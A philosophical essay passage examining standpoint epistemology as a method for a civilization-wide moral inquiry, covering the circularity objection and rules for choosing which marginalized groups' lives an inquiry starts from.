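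Tam disputes one of Anderson's main examples, the abolition of the British slave trade in 1807. The people who founded the abolition society in 1787, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were mostly white Britons, and enslaved people in the colonies had no equal or direct part in the movement. Tam also thinks that many Britons already knew slavery was wrong. On this view, a shared commitment to national honor held them back, because honor had seemed to require supporting the trade. The abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that honor required ending it.

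Tam is probably right that the movement was less democratic than Anderson's theory requires, although Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, campaigned in Britain and published a widely read autobiography. But Harding asks for less than Anderson. White campaigners who gathered and printed testimony about the slave ships started, at least in part, from enslaved people's lives, and Harding says outsiders can do that. Tam's point about honor is more troubling for a long reflection. If people sometimes know what is right and do something else because their group expects it, humanity could reach the correct answer without acting on it.

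#### When argument worked

Argument has sometimes changed minds without a movement's disruptions. William Henry Brisbane was born in 1806 into a slaveholding family in South Carolina. As the editor of a Baptist newspaper in 1835, he attacked religious critics of slavery, according to Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery*. Then he tried to refute the antislavery position of Francis Wayland, a prominent Baptist educator, and found that he couldn't. He moved north, freed the people he had enslaved, who had made up much of his wealth, and became an abolitionist. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840* includes his speech describing the change.

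Brisbane is a counterexample to any claim that powerful people never listen to reasons until forced to. He changed his mind against his own interests, persuaded by an argument from another educated white man. It is harder to say how often this happened. Other slaveholders met the same arguments and kept their slaves, and historians remember Brisbane partly because he was unusual. By the time he wrote about slavery, abolitionists had also already made it something a Southern editor had to defend.

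Wayland's position also shows a limit of such arguments. In his textbook *The Elements of Moral Science*, he concluded that masters had a duty to free their slaves, and that until then slaves had a duty to obey. An enslaved reader would have been more likely than Brisbane to object to the duty to obey.

Some members of dominant groups saw that slavery was wrong much earlier. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes a 1688 Quaker manifesto from Pennsylvania as the world's first unreserved denunciation of slavery. But a large movement took another century to form, and until then most people's consciences were untroubled. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that the slave trader John Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about his work. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists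 had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Newton's path was probably more typical than the Quakers', which suggests that good arguments can exist for a long time before they have much effect.

### Reflective equilibrium under ideology

Philosophers usually test moral views by reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases in light of each other until they fit. Haslanger (2020) argues in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* that under ideology this method risks favoring the status quo.

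People coordinate their lives with shared meanings, scripts and default assumptions. Sally Haslanger calls these an ideology when they sustain injustice by distorting or hiding it, or when they keep people from recognizing what is valuable. An ideology in her sense isn't a set of false beliefs, and people absorb it mostly by taking part in everyday practices. Haslanger follows the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who wrote that schoolchildren learn reading and arithmetic together with the attitudes that suit the jobs they are likely to get. Those who learn both well behave as expected without anyone forcing them.

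Suppose that, in the inquiry about frail parents, most people judge that a daughter who lives nearby and refuses to help is selfish, and that her brother, who works long hours in another city, is not. The principle that the most available child should do the caring fits both judgments. Someone then points out a daughter with a demanding job whom nobody blames for refusing, and the inquirers add an exception for demanding jobs. The result is coherent, but nothing in the process prompted anyone to ask why daughters are so often the ones who live nearby and have jobs that people consider easy to leave.

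Defenders of reflective equilibrium can fairly reply that a wider version of it also takes in rival moral theories, social science and other people's judgments. Haslanger relies on considered judgments too, since she says that people don't need a theory to know that slavery is wrong. But somebody has to supply the rival views, and Harding's advice is best understood as a way to do that. Inquirers could follow it and still use reflective equilibrium to work through what they find.

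Haslanger doubts that bringing in people from different positions and taking what they say at face value is enough. Those who live under an unjust practice may know it thoroughly without knowing what is wrong with it. A home care worker might regard low pay as natural for kind work. Others feel a vague dissatisfaction, and still others have a full critique, so the group won't easily agree. Patricia Hill Collins is more optimistic, at least about Black women, and holds that Black feminist thought expresses a consciousness they already have. Haslanger grants that this is often true, but thinks some groups are more deeply involved in the practices that harm them.

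One remedy is consciousness raising, in which people come to see their social circumstances in a way their old moral framework did not allow. Haslanger adds that some new ways of seeing are unwarranted, so a group's sense that it now sees more clearly proves little. When the process goes well, the group's members gain what she calls a pro tanto claim against others, meaning a claim that counts but that other claims can outweigh. Such a claim is an objection that deserves an answer, but it falls well short of authority to decide the question.

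#### Suffering and judgment

People sometimes defend the stronger claim about moral judgment by saying that those who have suffered an injustice understand it best. This is partly right. In *The epistemology of justice*, Anderson regards moral sentiments as vital resources for discovering what justice requires, and a person's resentment can draw attention to a wrong that a bystander would overlook.

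Suffering can also distort judgment. People who can't escape a bad situation may lower their expectations until it seems acceptable. Others give their own injury too much weight, or blame the wrong person, as when a care worker resents a family for low wages that a finance ministry has set. Haslanger notes that a critique may threaten identities that people's self-esteem depends on, and this gives oppressed people a motive to reject it too.

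Anderson's argument about interest raises a further difficulty. If having a stake in the outcome biases slaveholders, it should also bias enslaved people, who had the largest stake. Their interest coincided with justice, but a method can't depend on that always happening. Anderson can reply that slaveholders, unlike enslaved people, could act on their bias without answering to anyone. This supports giving both sides the power to demand answers, but it doesn't show that either side weighs reasons better once they have it.

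Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin doubt that any single way of reasoning could handle all these distortions. In two companion 2013 articles, *Situating Moral Justification* and *Naturalizing Moral Justification*, they ask how people who have unequal power or don't share a culture can justify moral claims to one another. They argue that some influential methods are easily used to rationalize the views of the powerful. One is discourse ethics, which tests a norm by whether everyone affected could accept it in free and equal discussion. They conclude that philosophers should stop looking for an all-purpose method and study real disputes to learn which ways of reasoning work in which settings.

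This counts against running the same procedure across a civilization. A public hearing might bring out good objections in a town where care workers have a strong union, but none in a town where their employers sit in the front row.

### What the method could claim about moral truth

How much the method could achieve also depends on what moral truths are, if any exist. Haslanger leaves that question open, as Ord does when he describes the aim of the long reflection.

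If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, a whole civilization can be wrong about them, just as every laboratory can be wrong about a compound that glows. Supporters of the method could then claim that it removes a known source of error, because slaveholders had a motive to believe slavery was good whether or not it was. But removing one source of error doesn't show that the remaining beliefs are true. It is also hard to see why a person's place in a hierarchy would give them better access to truths that don't depend on people.

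The method looks best if moral truths are whatever suitable deliberation would yield. Anderson, who holds a view of this kind, told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that the principles of right and wrong are those "we can will together". What people can accept is partly an empirical question, so leaving out a group means missing some of the evidence about right and wrong. On this view, the refusal of hundreds of thousands of people to accept slavery is strong evidence against it. But the view gives weight to everyone's acceptance, including that of the powerful. It therefore supports starting with marginalized people to correct for past deliberations that ignored them, but doesn't give them permanent priority. It also needs an account of which refusals count, since many people refuse to accept taxes.

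If there are no moral truths, people using the method can still find facts and raise objections, and these can matter by people's own standards. An official who values fairness and learns who does the care work may want a different policy. But the method could not make the official's values more correct. An official who was indifferent to care workers would not be making a mistake, and starting inquiry from care workers' lives would itself express a value, such as Harding's commitment to democracy.

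## The objection that the method presupposes who is marginalized

Before an inquiry can start from care workers' lives, somebody has to decide that care workers are marginalized. In the inquiry into what adult children owe to frail parents, one adviser might nominate the care workers because they earn so little. Another might reply that they chose flexible jobs, and that the inquiry should start from families too poor to hire them. A third might nominate the parents. Wage statistics are relevant but can't settle the dispute, because the advisers disagree about what low pay or dependence on others indicates. Each adviser relies on a theory of how the society works, and critics of standpoint theory think this makes the method circular.

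### The circle

The objection has five steps:

1. To start from marginalized lives, an inquirer must know whose lives are marginalized.
2. Knowing that takes a social theory, meaning an account of who has power over whom and how.
3. People can justify a social theory only from a standpoint, and some standpoints are better for this than others.
4. The inquirer therefore needs a good standpoint in order to choose the theory.
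5. But the inquirer needs the theory in order to tell which standpoints are good.

Helen Longino raised the problem in 1993. If standpoint theorists need a standpoint to justify the theory they use to choose a standpoint, she asked, "What is that standpoint and how do we identify it?" *Non-Ideal Epistemology in a Social World* (Saint-Croix 2018) explains why there is no good answer. If identifying that standpoint takes a further theory, and justifying that theory takes a further standpoint, the justification never ends. If the same theory and standpoint support each other, the justification is circular, and a dominant group could justify its own standpoint in the same way. For example, an aristocrat might claim that only people raised to govern understand government, and defend the claim by saying that it is obvious to anyone raised to govern.

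*Can Standpoint Epistemology Avoid Inconsistency, Circularity, and Unnecessariness?* (Cormick 2022) quotes an older version of the objection, which the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh made about Marx in 1982. Parekh argued that if no theorist can rise above a class point of view, Marx must have worked out his theory of knowledge from the proletariat's. The proletarian point of view would then be its own judge, and "it alone can offer the truth about capitalism because it says so!" Martyn Hammersley made the same complaint in 2011 about letting only the people a standpoint theory favors judge whether that theory is valid.

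The problem comes mostly from step 3, which someone could reject while accepting much of standpoint theory. Saint-Croix associates it with Nancy Hartsock's early work. Hartsock thought that the kind of work women do gives them more accurate beliefs about society and nature in general. If standpoints affect beliefs that broadly, they must also affect social theory. Saint-Croix prefers the more modest accounts of Harding and Patricia Hill Collins, and compares occupying a standpoint to having a trade. A mechanic knows what a rattle means. Similarly, a Muslim woman in the United States may learn that a certain look indicates a subtle kind of prejudice, while other people would notice the look and conclude nothing.

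Saint-Croix holds that Longino's problem doesn't arise for a theory this modest, because people can find out that mechanics are good with engines without being mechanics. She seems to be right about the circularity, but steps 1 and 2 remain. Customers can check a mechanic by seeing whether the car runs. An inquirer deciding whose interpretation of a look to trust needs a comparable check before learning to interpret looks.

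A standpoint theorist might instead try to exempt theories about standpoints from step 3. Cormick finds this move in the Marxist Michael Löwy. Löwy holds that people can't settle disputes in social science neutrally, because everyone has a class point of view. He still ranks the proletariat's point of view first, because he thinks workers need the truth while the bourgeoisie benefits from illusions. Cormick objects that Löwy gives no reason to think people can judge this argument any more neutrally than the disputes it is meant to settle. The argument also assumes that workers are oppressed, which some people deny. Cormick's example is Robert Nozick's claim that private property benefits even people who own none, because it increases what a society produces. An economist could test that claim against evidence, but Löwy can't appeal to the result, since he thinks such evidence counts only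 relative to a class.

### If anyone can tell who is marginalized

If ordinary evidence is enough to show who is marginalized, the circle disappears, but Parekh thinks the standpoint then becomes unnecessary. Marx must already have known what capitalism was like to conclude that it is visible only from the workers' side, so he didn't need their point of view to find out. Love of All Wisdom's *Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026) gives the example of Friedrich Engels, a bourgeois who seems to have understood matters better than most workers did, even if Marx's theory is largely correct.

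The difference between a social location and a standpoint helps answer the counterexample of Engels. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole 2023) argues that being marginalized is necessary for the advantages of a social location, but neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching a standpoint. Engels worked for his family's firm in Manchester and studied the workers' districts before he wrote his book about them. He may therefore be an outsider who learned from workers' lives, and so a poor example of someone who managed without them. But this defense makes an inquirer's job harder, because if some factory owners' sons have the standpoint and some workers lack it, they can't find the people who have it just by listing workers.

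Parekh's argument refutes the claim that *only* workers can know what capitalism is like. It doesn't show that workers have nothing to add, because identifying who is likely to know something usually takes much less knowledge than those people have. Toole imagines a contractor without disabilities who has to make a city block accessible. The contractor could learn from a survey which residents use wheelchairs without knowing which curb stops them. Likewise, a ministry can learn from payrolls and committee lists that care workers are poor and have no say in policy, without being able to guess what they would ask.

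The standpoint does become redundant if the theory used to choose a group already contains everything the group is expected to contribute. Officials who pick care workers because they believe that families exploit daughters' devotion will expect the workers to raise questions about exploitation. If the officials hear or record only those questions, the interviews add nothing to the theory they started with.

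Saint-Croix discusses a related worry, which she calls the "harvest response". A research community might collect marginalized people's testimony, add it to the evidence and then stop involving them. Saint-Croix locates much of a standpoint's benefit in the ability to interpret evidence, so collecting what marginalized people already know isn't enough. If care workers are no longer involved, for example, they can't help interpret evidence that arrives later.

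### Ashton's relativism

The philosopher Natalie Ashton, in *Relativising Epistemic Advantage*, accepts that standpoint theorists rank standpoints from a standpoint, and denies that this is a problem. She thinks it makes them relativists about justification, which she defines by three claims:

- A belief is justified only relative to some system or practice for assessing beliefs.
- There is, or could be, more than one such system.
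- There is no neutral way to rank the systems.

Standpoint theorists usually deny that they are relativists because they consider some standpoints better than others. Ashton replies that relativists can also rank standpoints, as long as they don't claim that the ranking is neutral. When standpoint theorists reject relativism, they are really rejecting the idea that all systems are equally correct. In *Scientific Perspectives, Feminist Standpoints, and Non-Silly Relativism* (2020), Ashton argues that consistent relativists must reject this idea too, because calling all systems equal is itself a ranking from a neutral position.

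Ashton's main example is José Medina's version of standpoint theory. Medina thinks that privilege tends to make people arrogant and closed-minded, while oppressed people get practice engaging with views that conflict with their own. He recommends keeping perspectives in balance, which he distinguishes from giving them equal weight. Ashton points out that somebody has to judge when the balance is right, and on her reading of the theory, that judgment also depends on a standpoint.

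Ashton's position is consistent, but it gives outsiders no reason to adopt the method. Cormick observes that on this view people can see that a standpoint is superior only after adopting it, so its superiority can't be their reason for adopting it. He quotes Saint-Croix, who says in a later article that circular justifications will be "of little help" in persuading people in power to change. If a feminist told the minister that the feminist standpoint is better, judged from the feminist standpoint, the minister could agree and still change nothing.

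Presupposing who is marginalized may be tolerable in a university, where researchers who dislike a method can use a different one. But a long reflection would end in choices that bind everybody, so anyone can reasonably ask why the inquiry began where it did. If the answer persuades only those who already agree, the organizers would be relying on their power to set the agenda.

However, people who lack neutral ground can still agree on some things. The minister and the feminist may assess beliefs in different ways but agree about how many hours daughters spend on care. An argument that uses only what both accept might not be neutral in Ashton's sense, but it would give each of them a reason to accept its conclusion.

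### Ranking standpoints by their record

Cormick's own solution is an argument of this kind. Inquirers begin with something they know independently of the standpoint in question and check which research communities have been good at noticing it. They then prefer communities like those when they organize research into things they don't yet know. Cormick compares this to checking a clock several times against the correct time, known from another source, and afterwards relying on the clock alone.

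The method isn't circular, because the known facts used to check the standpoint don't depend on it. The standpoint isn't redundant, because it will help inquirers discover other facts. Cormick also limits the ranking to guiding decisions about how to conduct research, such as whom to include. Inquirers may not use it to decide which of two competing accounts of society is true.

#### The mock juries

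Cormick's example of such a check is an experiment that Medina discusses. For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Washtenaw County, Michigan, most of whom were there on jury duty. He formed 29 mock juries of six, of which 14 were all White and 15 had four White and two Black members. The other 26 people were alternates, who left before the discussions. Each jury watched a half-hour summary of a real trial in which a Black man was charged with sexual assault, then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. About half the juries had first answered questions about racism, but this had no reliable effect on what they discussed.

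| Measure | Mixed juries | All-White juries | Statistically significant difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case facts discussed | 30.5 | 25.9 | Yes |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Points raised about race | 3.8 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Mentions of racism | 1.35 | 0.93 | No |
| Juries where someone objected to discussing racism, out of those where it came up | 2 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Yes |

Medina, in a summary that Cormick quotes, says that mixed juries raised concerns about racism more often, and that their White members were more likely to do so than their Black members. Sommers's averages differed in those directions, but neither difference was statistically significant. The clearer result is that White jurors behaved differently on mixed juries. They raised an average of 5.3 new facts each, compared with 4.3 on all-White juries, and made fewer errors. Even before any discussion, 34%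 of them voted guilty, compared with 51% of White jurors on all-White juries.

This is good evidence that a group's membership can affect how carefully it works, but much weaker evidence about standpoints. The Black jurors were picked from a jury pool or recruited through a newspaper, and the experiment didn't require them to have worked out a shared critical understanding of anything. Sommers had no all-Black juries and no juries mixed in some other way, so he couldn't separate the effect of including marginalized people from the effect of variety. He suggests that White jurors in mixed groups were trying to avoid prejudice, but he didn't measure that.

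The factual errors come closest to Cormick's clock, because the coders could check jurors' statements against the video. They had no such check on whether racism had affected the trial. The coders could see which juries were mixed, but they didn't know what Sommers expected to find. Sommers also couldn't compare verdicts, since only one jury convicted.

Counting how often a group notices something also ignores false alarms. Suppose racism distorts 20 of 100 trials. One type of jury raises the issue in 18 of those 20, but also in 72 of the other 80. Another type raises it in 12 of the 20 and in only 8 of the 80. The first type is more sensitive, which is Cormick's word for what he wants, but only 20% of its alarms are correct, the same as if it had picked trials at random, compared with 60% for the second. Consulting the first type might still help an inquiry that only investigated each alarm,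 since it would miss just two cases, though it would waste a lot of time. If the inquiry treated every alarm as correct, it would do far better with the second type.

#### The record of feminist research

Cormick acknowledges that a few studies in artificial conditions can't support a general claim. A larger body of evidence comes from the history of research that began from women's lives, which Wylie surveys in her 2012 presidential address, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*. In the 1970s and 1980s, women compared their experiences at work and described patterns that employers had overlooked or denied. Researchers later documented many of these patterns using national databases and models of pay that control for other explanations. Someone with no sympathy for feminism could check those models, so they provide the kind of confirmation Cormick's test requires.

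The questions were often sounder than the first answers to them. Anthropologists who asked what women did in hunting societies learned that in some regions women's foraging supplied as much as 70% of the group's food. Earlier observers had recorded small game as "hunted" when men caught it and "gathered" when women did. Some researchers then proposed that women's foraging had driven human evolution, but within a decade feminist critics found this theory as flawed as the male-hunter theory it had replaced. The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected that Lawrence Kohlberg had based his stages of moral development on interviews with boys and treated girls' different answers as a sign of slower development. Wylie thinks the criticism exposed a real bias. Gilligan's own alternative also drew sharp criticism, and she had significantly changed it within five years.

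Wylie's cases, like the primatology example, may be unrepresentative because historians tend to remember the successful questions. They still support consulting neglected groups about what to investigate, but they give much less support to accepting the first theory that emerges.

### Known answers in ethics

A test like Cormick's is harder to run on moral questions, because it needs answers that people already know. Toole discusses an example in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Each trusts the other's arithmetic because they have disagreed before and been right equally often. They could have used a calculator to find out who was right each time, but people have no similar way to check answers about what children owe their parents.

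Even the choice of whom to test may depend on moral views. People who call a group marginalized usually mean that its disadvantage is wrongful. A man in prison for fraud has little power and a bad reputation, but whether he is marginalized depends on whether his punishment is just. Whether pigs are marginalized depends on how much their suffering matters, which a long reflection would have to consider. Inquirers can avoid part of the problem by using the word descriptively, for anyone with little power or standing. The prisoner then qualifies whether or not his punishment is just. But someone must still decide which kinds of power count and who belongs to the society, and the rules for choosing starting groups have to address both questions.

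#### Harding's commitment to democracy

Harding's claim that democracy-advancing values have made beliefs less distorted creates a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* says the whole field aims to reform inquiry so that it serves women and other subordinated groups. An inquiry in this tradition therefore begins with moral commitments, such as the principle that people who bear the consequences of a decision should share in making it. People who favor rule by clergy, a single party or experts would dispute that principle, and a reflection on all of humanity's values is supposed to examine such disputes.

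Harding could defend democratic values as a means of finding errors, without assuming that they are right in themselves. Whether they do help find errors is an empirical question, but testing this requires a way to recognize less distorted beliefs that doesn't already favor democracy. Researchers have one for beliefs about pay or diet, but it is unclear what they would use for moral beliefs. In a later chapter, *Evidence, Relativism and Progress in Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Ashton counts identifying a standard of progress among the difficulties for standpoint theory, and the difficulty is greater when the progress is moral.

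The inquiry could put its own democratic principle on the agenda and invite the ablest critics to attack it, as strong reflexivity would seem to require. But someone would then have to decide whether the critics were right. A vote of all the participants would make the democratic principle its own judge, as Parekh said of the proletariat, and leaving the decision to a council of experts would concede the critics' case before the debate began.

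Harding's method shares this defect with other methods, because nobody can question everything at once. A reflection run by philosophers, for example, would take for granted that arguments matter more than ancestry. But the organizers still couldn't honestly tell the critics of democracy that the process was neutral. They could only say which values it had held fixed, and promise to take no irreversible step that depended on those values while the dispute was open.

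#### Slavery as a test case

If we know the answer to any moral question, we know that slavery was wrong. People with very different religions and moral theories now agree that it was. Cormick mentions philosophers who answer relativists by starting from cases of knowledge that everybody recognizes, and moral inquirers could treat slavery in the same way. On Elizabeth Anderson's account, today's agreement owes a lot to enslaved people's own resistance. That needn't make the argument circular, because the origin of a belief is separate from the reasons people now have for it, just as a blood test can confirm an illness that the patient was the first to suspect.

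Slavery is also an unusually favorable case, because the people with the least power were plainly right. The European witch trials, which almost everyone now condemns, are a harder case. Accusations often came from ordinary villagers, and some early restraint came from powerful judges, such as those of the high court in Paris. The marginalized group's record is terrible if that group is the villagers, but good if it is the accused, many of whom were poor old women, since the accused often insisted on their innocence until they were tortured. An inquirer therefore has to decide who was marginalized before scoring the test meant to justify starting from marginalized people. For moral questions, step 1 of the objection also applies to Cormick's solution.

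A few cases also don't establish much. Suppose we start with even odds between two hypotheses: the group gets moral questions right 80% of the time, or it does no better than chance. If the group was right in eight of ten independent cases, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 87%. But it would be hard to find ten moral questions that nearly everyone considers settled, that arose independently, and for which historians know what each group believed at the time. Even a good record on slavery and similar wrongs might not carry over to very different questions, such as whether it would be good to fill other planets with happy people.

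Someone who still defends slavery will reject the test, and nothing in Cormick's argument would change his mind. Cormick accepts this sort of limitation. He thinks inquirers must either take some knowledge as unproblematic or give up offering any reason to adopt a standpoint. The inquiry can go ahead without the defender's consent. The defender can still ask questions and have people examine his arguments, but the organizers shouldn't say that the test has refuted him.

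Defenders of slavery are rare today, so it matters little if the test fails to persuade them, but many people still oppose equality for women. If the inquiry counted women's equality as a known answer, its test would convince mainly those who already agreed, which was the problem with Ashton's reply. If it left out every question that large numbers of people disagree on, it would have only a handful of extreme cases to test anyone on.

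### Choosing questions and deciding answers

The objection succeeds almost completely against a rule that whatever the marginalized group concludes after reflection is correct. Suppose the inquiry into frail parents had adopted this rule. The adviser who got care workers classified as the marginalized group would then have largely chosen the answer, and a rival who wanted a different answer would only have needed to get the parents classified that way instead. No group has a long enough record on moral questions to justify such authority.

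Harding's rule concerns where to get questions, and mistakes in applying it do less harm. If the ministry starts from a group that turns out to be powerful, it will investigate some questions that weren't worth the effort, but it will judge the answers by the same standards as before. It can also start from the care workers, the poor families and the parents without deciding which adviser's theory is right. The theory only has to be good enough to suggest where to look, and the inquiry's findings can change it. Doctors similarly choose a blood test based on a provisional diagnosis and then revise the diagnosis.

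A rule about questions is also easier to test, because testing it doesn't require knowing the right moral answers. An inquiry could collect objections to current policy from care workers, civil servants and a random sample of the public, and remove any sign of who made them. A mixed panel that included skeptics of the method would then mark the objections that were new to them and deserved a reply. If the panel marked the care workers' objections no more often than the others, Parekh's charge of redundancy would look right in this case, though not certain, since a shared assumption might have led the panel to dismiss the best objection.

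Part of the objection still applies to a rule about questions. Inquirers have limited time, and early questions influence which later ones occur to them, so the choice of starting groups can bias the answers without deciding them. There may also be groups that no adviser's theory identifies, and nobody will notice that their questions are missing. Wylie recalls Carmita Wood, whose experience at work had no accepted name until activists began to call it sexual harassment. An official listing mistreated workers before then would have had no category for people like her. In Wylie's account, women recognized patterns of this kind by comparing experiences that each had assumed were hers alone.

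## Choosing whose lives to start from

Nobody has a neutral theory of who is marginalized, but organizers can choose starting groups in a way that lets other people see and dispute their assumptions. They don't have to decide who has suffered most, because they are choosing groups for the fairly modest purpose of finding new questions, not to compensate anyone. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that bringing different social groups into democratic decisions makes justice more likely, partly because it adds to what the participants know about their society.

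The inquiry's designers could use a fixed list of groups, let groups nominate themselves, choose different groups for each topic, or score groups on measured criteria.

### Fixed lists

In the early 1990s, some Canadians wanted to reserve seats in Parliament for disadvantaged groups. *Group Representation in Canadian Politics* (Kymlicka, 1993) reports that women made up more than half the population but only 13% of federal MPs. The National Action Committee on the Status of Women proposed giving women half the seats in the Senate and ethnic minorities a proportional share.

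A list like this keeps organizers from leaving out groups they would rather not hear from. If care workers are on it, a ministry can't drop them when their questions become embarrassing. But whoever writes the list has great power over the inquiry, and groups that are already organized can lobby to get on it.

Lists of groups also hide differences within each group. Kymlicka points out that if men can't represent women, someone can ask whether white women can represent women of colour, and then whether Asian women can represent African-Caribbean women. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, find the same difficulty in standpoint theory. Patricia Hill Collins developed a Black feminist standpoint partly because women don't share a single social position, but Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability.

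If organizers reserve seats for groups, it is hard to say how finely to divide those groups. Organizers who only want questions can stop dividing when smaller groups no longer raise different ones, but they have to talk to several subgroups to find this out, which takes time.

A group's best-placed members may also end up speaking for the whole group. Tilton and Toole describe a journalist who doubted that she was the right person to write about Blackness and offered the story to Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Black philosophy professor. Journalists can easily find professors, but a professor may know no more than a journalist about working night shifts in a care home.

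### Self-nomination

Groups could instead nominate themselves and give reasons. Harding provides some support for this. Hundleby explains in *Thinking Outside-In* that Harding took self-identification as the measure of social identity, partly because lesbians had so often had to live with other people's ideas of who they were. Hundleby adds that religious, ethnic and racial identities may also require a shared history or a community's formal recognition.

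Self-identification may establish who belongs to a group, but not whether the group is marginalized. Somebody has to judge the reasons for calling it marginalized, and under this rule that person has most of the power.

The rule also misses people who don't think of themselves as a group. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) gives the example of Jews in Vichy France who were so assimilated that they had no specifically Jewish identity until others marked them as Jews. The rule can also miss some frail parents, who can't apply because they have dementia, and care workers without residence permits, who may be afraid to apply. Organizers could reduce this problem by accepting nominations from outsiders, such as a patient's nurse.

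Self-nomination is the easiest of the four rules to game. A company that runs care homes could fund a "families' alliance" that asks for cheaper labor, and a large group could split into five associations and apply five times.

### Selection by topic

Hundleby notes that the relevance of a standpoint varies with the field, the time and the place. She cites Kristina Rolin's argument that standpoint theorists must show that a form of oppression matters to the subject under study. This suggests choosing groups separately for each topic. Speakers of a minority language, for example, might be a more obvious choice for an inquiry into schools than for one into frail parents.

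Whoever words the topic then has power over whose lives are included. Asking "Who should look after frail parents, and on what terms?" instead of "How much should sons and daughters contribute?" brings in care workers. Even a broad wording can miss people whose connection to the topic is hidden. For example, a migrant care worker may have left her own children with their grandmother in another country, and perhaps nobody in the ministry thinks of them as affected by its policy.

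Harding wants marginalized lives to supply the first questions, but this rule requires something like a question before anyone can choose whose lives to start from. Organizers can mostly avoid this problem by starting with a broad topic and asking the first groups who else is affected.

For a long reflection, the main advantage of this rule is that it gives no group permanent priority. A debate about property might start from the lives of very poor people, and one about what makes a life go well might start from the lives of disabled people. Hundleby notes that disabled people's lives are often better than people with typical abilities recognize.

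### Measured criteria

Scoring groups mostly moves the power to choose to whoever designs the score, though it looks more impartial than the other rules. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology*, a guide to a common way of measuring poverty, lists choices that the method leaves to its users, including what to measure, how badly off someone must be to count as deprived, and how much weight each deprivation gets. Published accounts of oppression and poverty can supply some of the criteria.

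#### Young's five forms of oppression

Young divides oppression into five forms. The examples come from applying them to the inquiry into frail parents.

| Form | Meaning | Possible example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | The results of one group's labor steadily go to benefit another | Care workers whose low pay makes care cheap for others |
| Marginalization | The economy can't or won't use a group's labor, and its members lose the chance to take a useful part in social life | Frail parents, including some with good pensions |
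| Powerlessness | People take orders, rarely give them, and have little control over their work | Care workers with no say over their schedules |
| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group's experience passes for the norm | Immigrant families who share care among cousins and find no box for this on the forms |
| Violence | People have reason to fear attack because they belong to a group | Foreign care workers whom strangers threaten on the way to work |

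Young uses "marginalized" more narrowly than Harding, whose use of the word is closer to what Young means by "oppressed". Care workers have jobs, so they aren't marginalized in Young's sense, though she would probably call them exploited and powerless.

For Young, a group is oppressed if it suffers at least one of the five forms. The groups she discusses in the United States include women, old people and working-class people, who together make up most of the population. She also thinks disputes about whose oppression is worse have often been fruitless. Her scheme is therefore useful for finding candidate groups, but it won't help organizers choose two from a list of twenty.

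Young derived the five forms from the situations of groups that social movements had already described as oppressed, so her scheme may be less suited to groups without a movement. Another critic, in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, objects that her way of defining groups produces arbitrary and inconsistent categories. Other lists would bring in different people. CRInfo's *Forms of oppression* (2005) also has five items, but one is retributive injustice, or unfairness in punishment, which would make some prisoners obvious candidates.

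#### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

The United Nations Development Programme and researchers at Oxford publish a global index of acute poverty based on ten indicators. *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* (Alkire and Selden, 2026) sets out all ten.

| Dimension | A household is deprived if | Weight of each indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Someone is undernourished; a child has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
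| Education | Nobody has completed six years of school; a school-aged child is not attending | 1/6 |
| Living standards | It cooks with solid fuel; lacks adequate sanitation; lacks safe water within a 30-minute round trip; has no electricity; has poor housing materials; owns at most one of a list of goods such as a phone or bicycle | 1/18 |

People are poor on this index if the weights of their household's deprivations add up to at least a third. A household that has lost a child and has neither electricity nor safe water scores 1/6 + 2/18, or 5/18, and just misses the cutoff. If it also cooks with wood, it reaches 6/18 and everyone in it counts as poor. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries as poor. More than half of the poor are children, who would be unlikely to nominate themselves.

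The index's definitions are precise and anyone can check them, but it doesn't measure political voice or coercion. It also treats everyone in a household alike, so a woman who never went to school doesn't count as deprived in schooling if her husband completed six years. An old person who is financially comfortable but ignored, whom Young would call marginalized, would not count as poor.

Places with similar poverty scores can also have different problems. Alkire and Selden compare two districts of Lesotho, Mohale's Hoek and Butha-Buthe, that have almost the same score. Lack of schooling contributes much more to poverty in Mohale's Hoek, and undernutrition contributes much more in Butha-Buthe. Someone looking for questions would learn more from this difference than from the scores.

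#### Five groups and two places

Suppose organizers have places for two of five groups. They score each group from 0 to 10 on poverty, lack of political voice and exposure to coercion, with higher scores meaning worse problems. The last four columns give each group's total, first with equal weights and then with each measure in turn counted twice. The two highest totals in each column are in bold.

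| Group | Poverty | Lack of voice | Coercion | Equal weights | Poverty doubled | Voice doubled | Coercion doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 | **23** | 16 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 19 | **25** | 20 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 | **17** | 21 | 21 | **26** |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | **18** | **24** | **24** | **24** |
| E | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

D gets a place each time. If every possible way of dividing the weight among the three measures is equally likely, D also has about a 93% chance of getting a place, while every other group has less than a 50% chance. E scores below A on every measure, so no weighting can put it ahead of A, and it gets a place only if poverty has more than five-sixths of the weight. The choice among A, B and C for the other place depends on which problem the organizers think matters most.

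D succeeds partly because the organizers add up the scores, which favors groups with moderate problems of every kind. If they instead admit any group that scores at least 9 on one measure, D drops out and three groups, A, B and C, qualify for two places.

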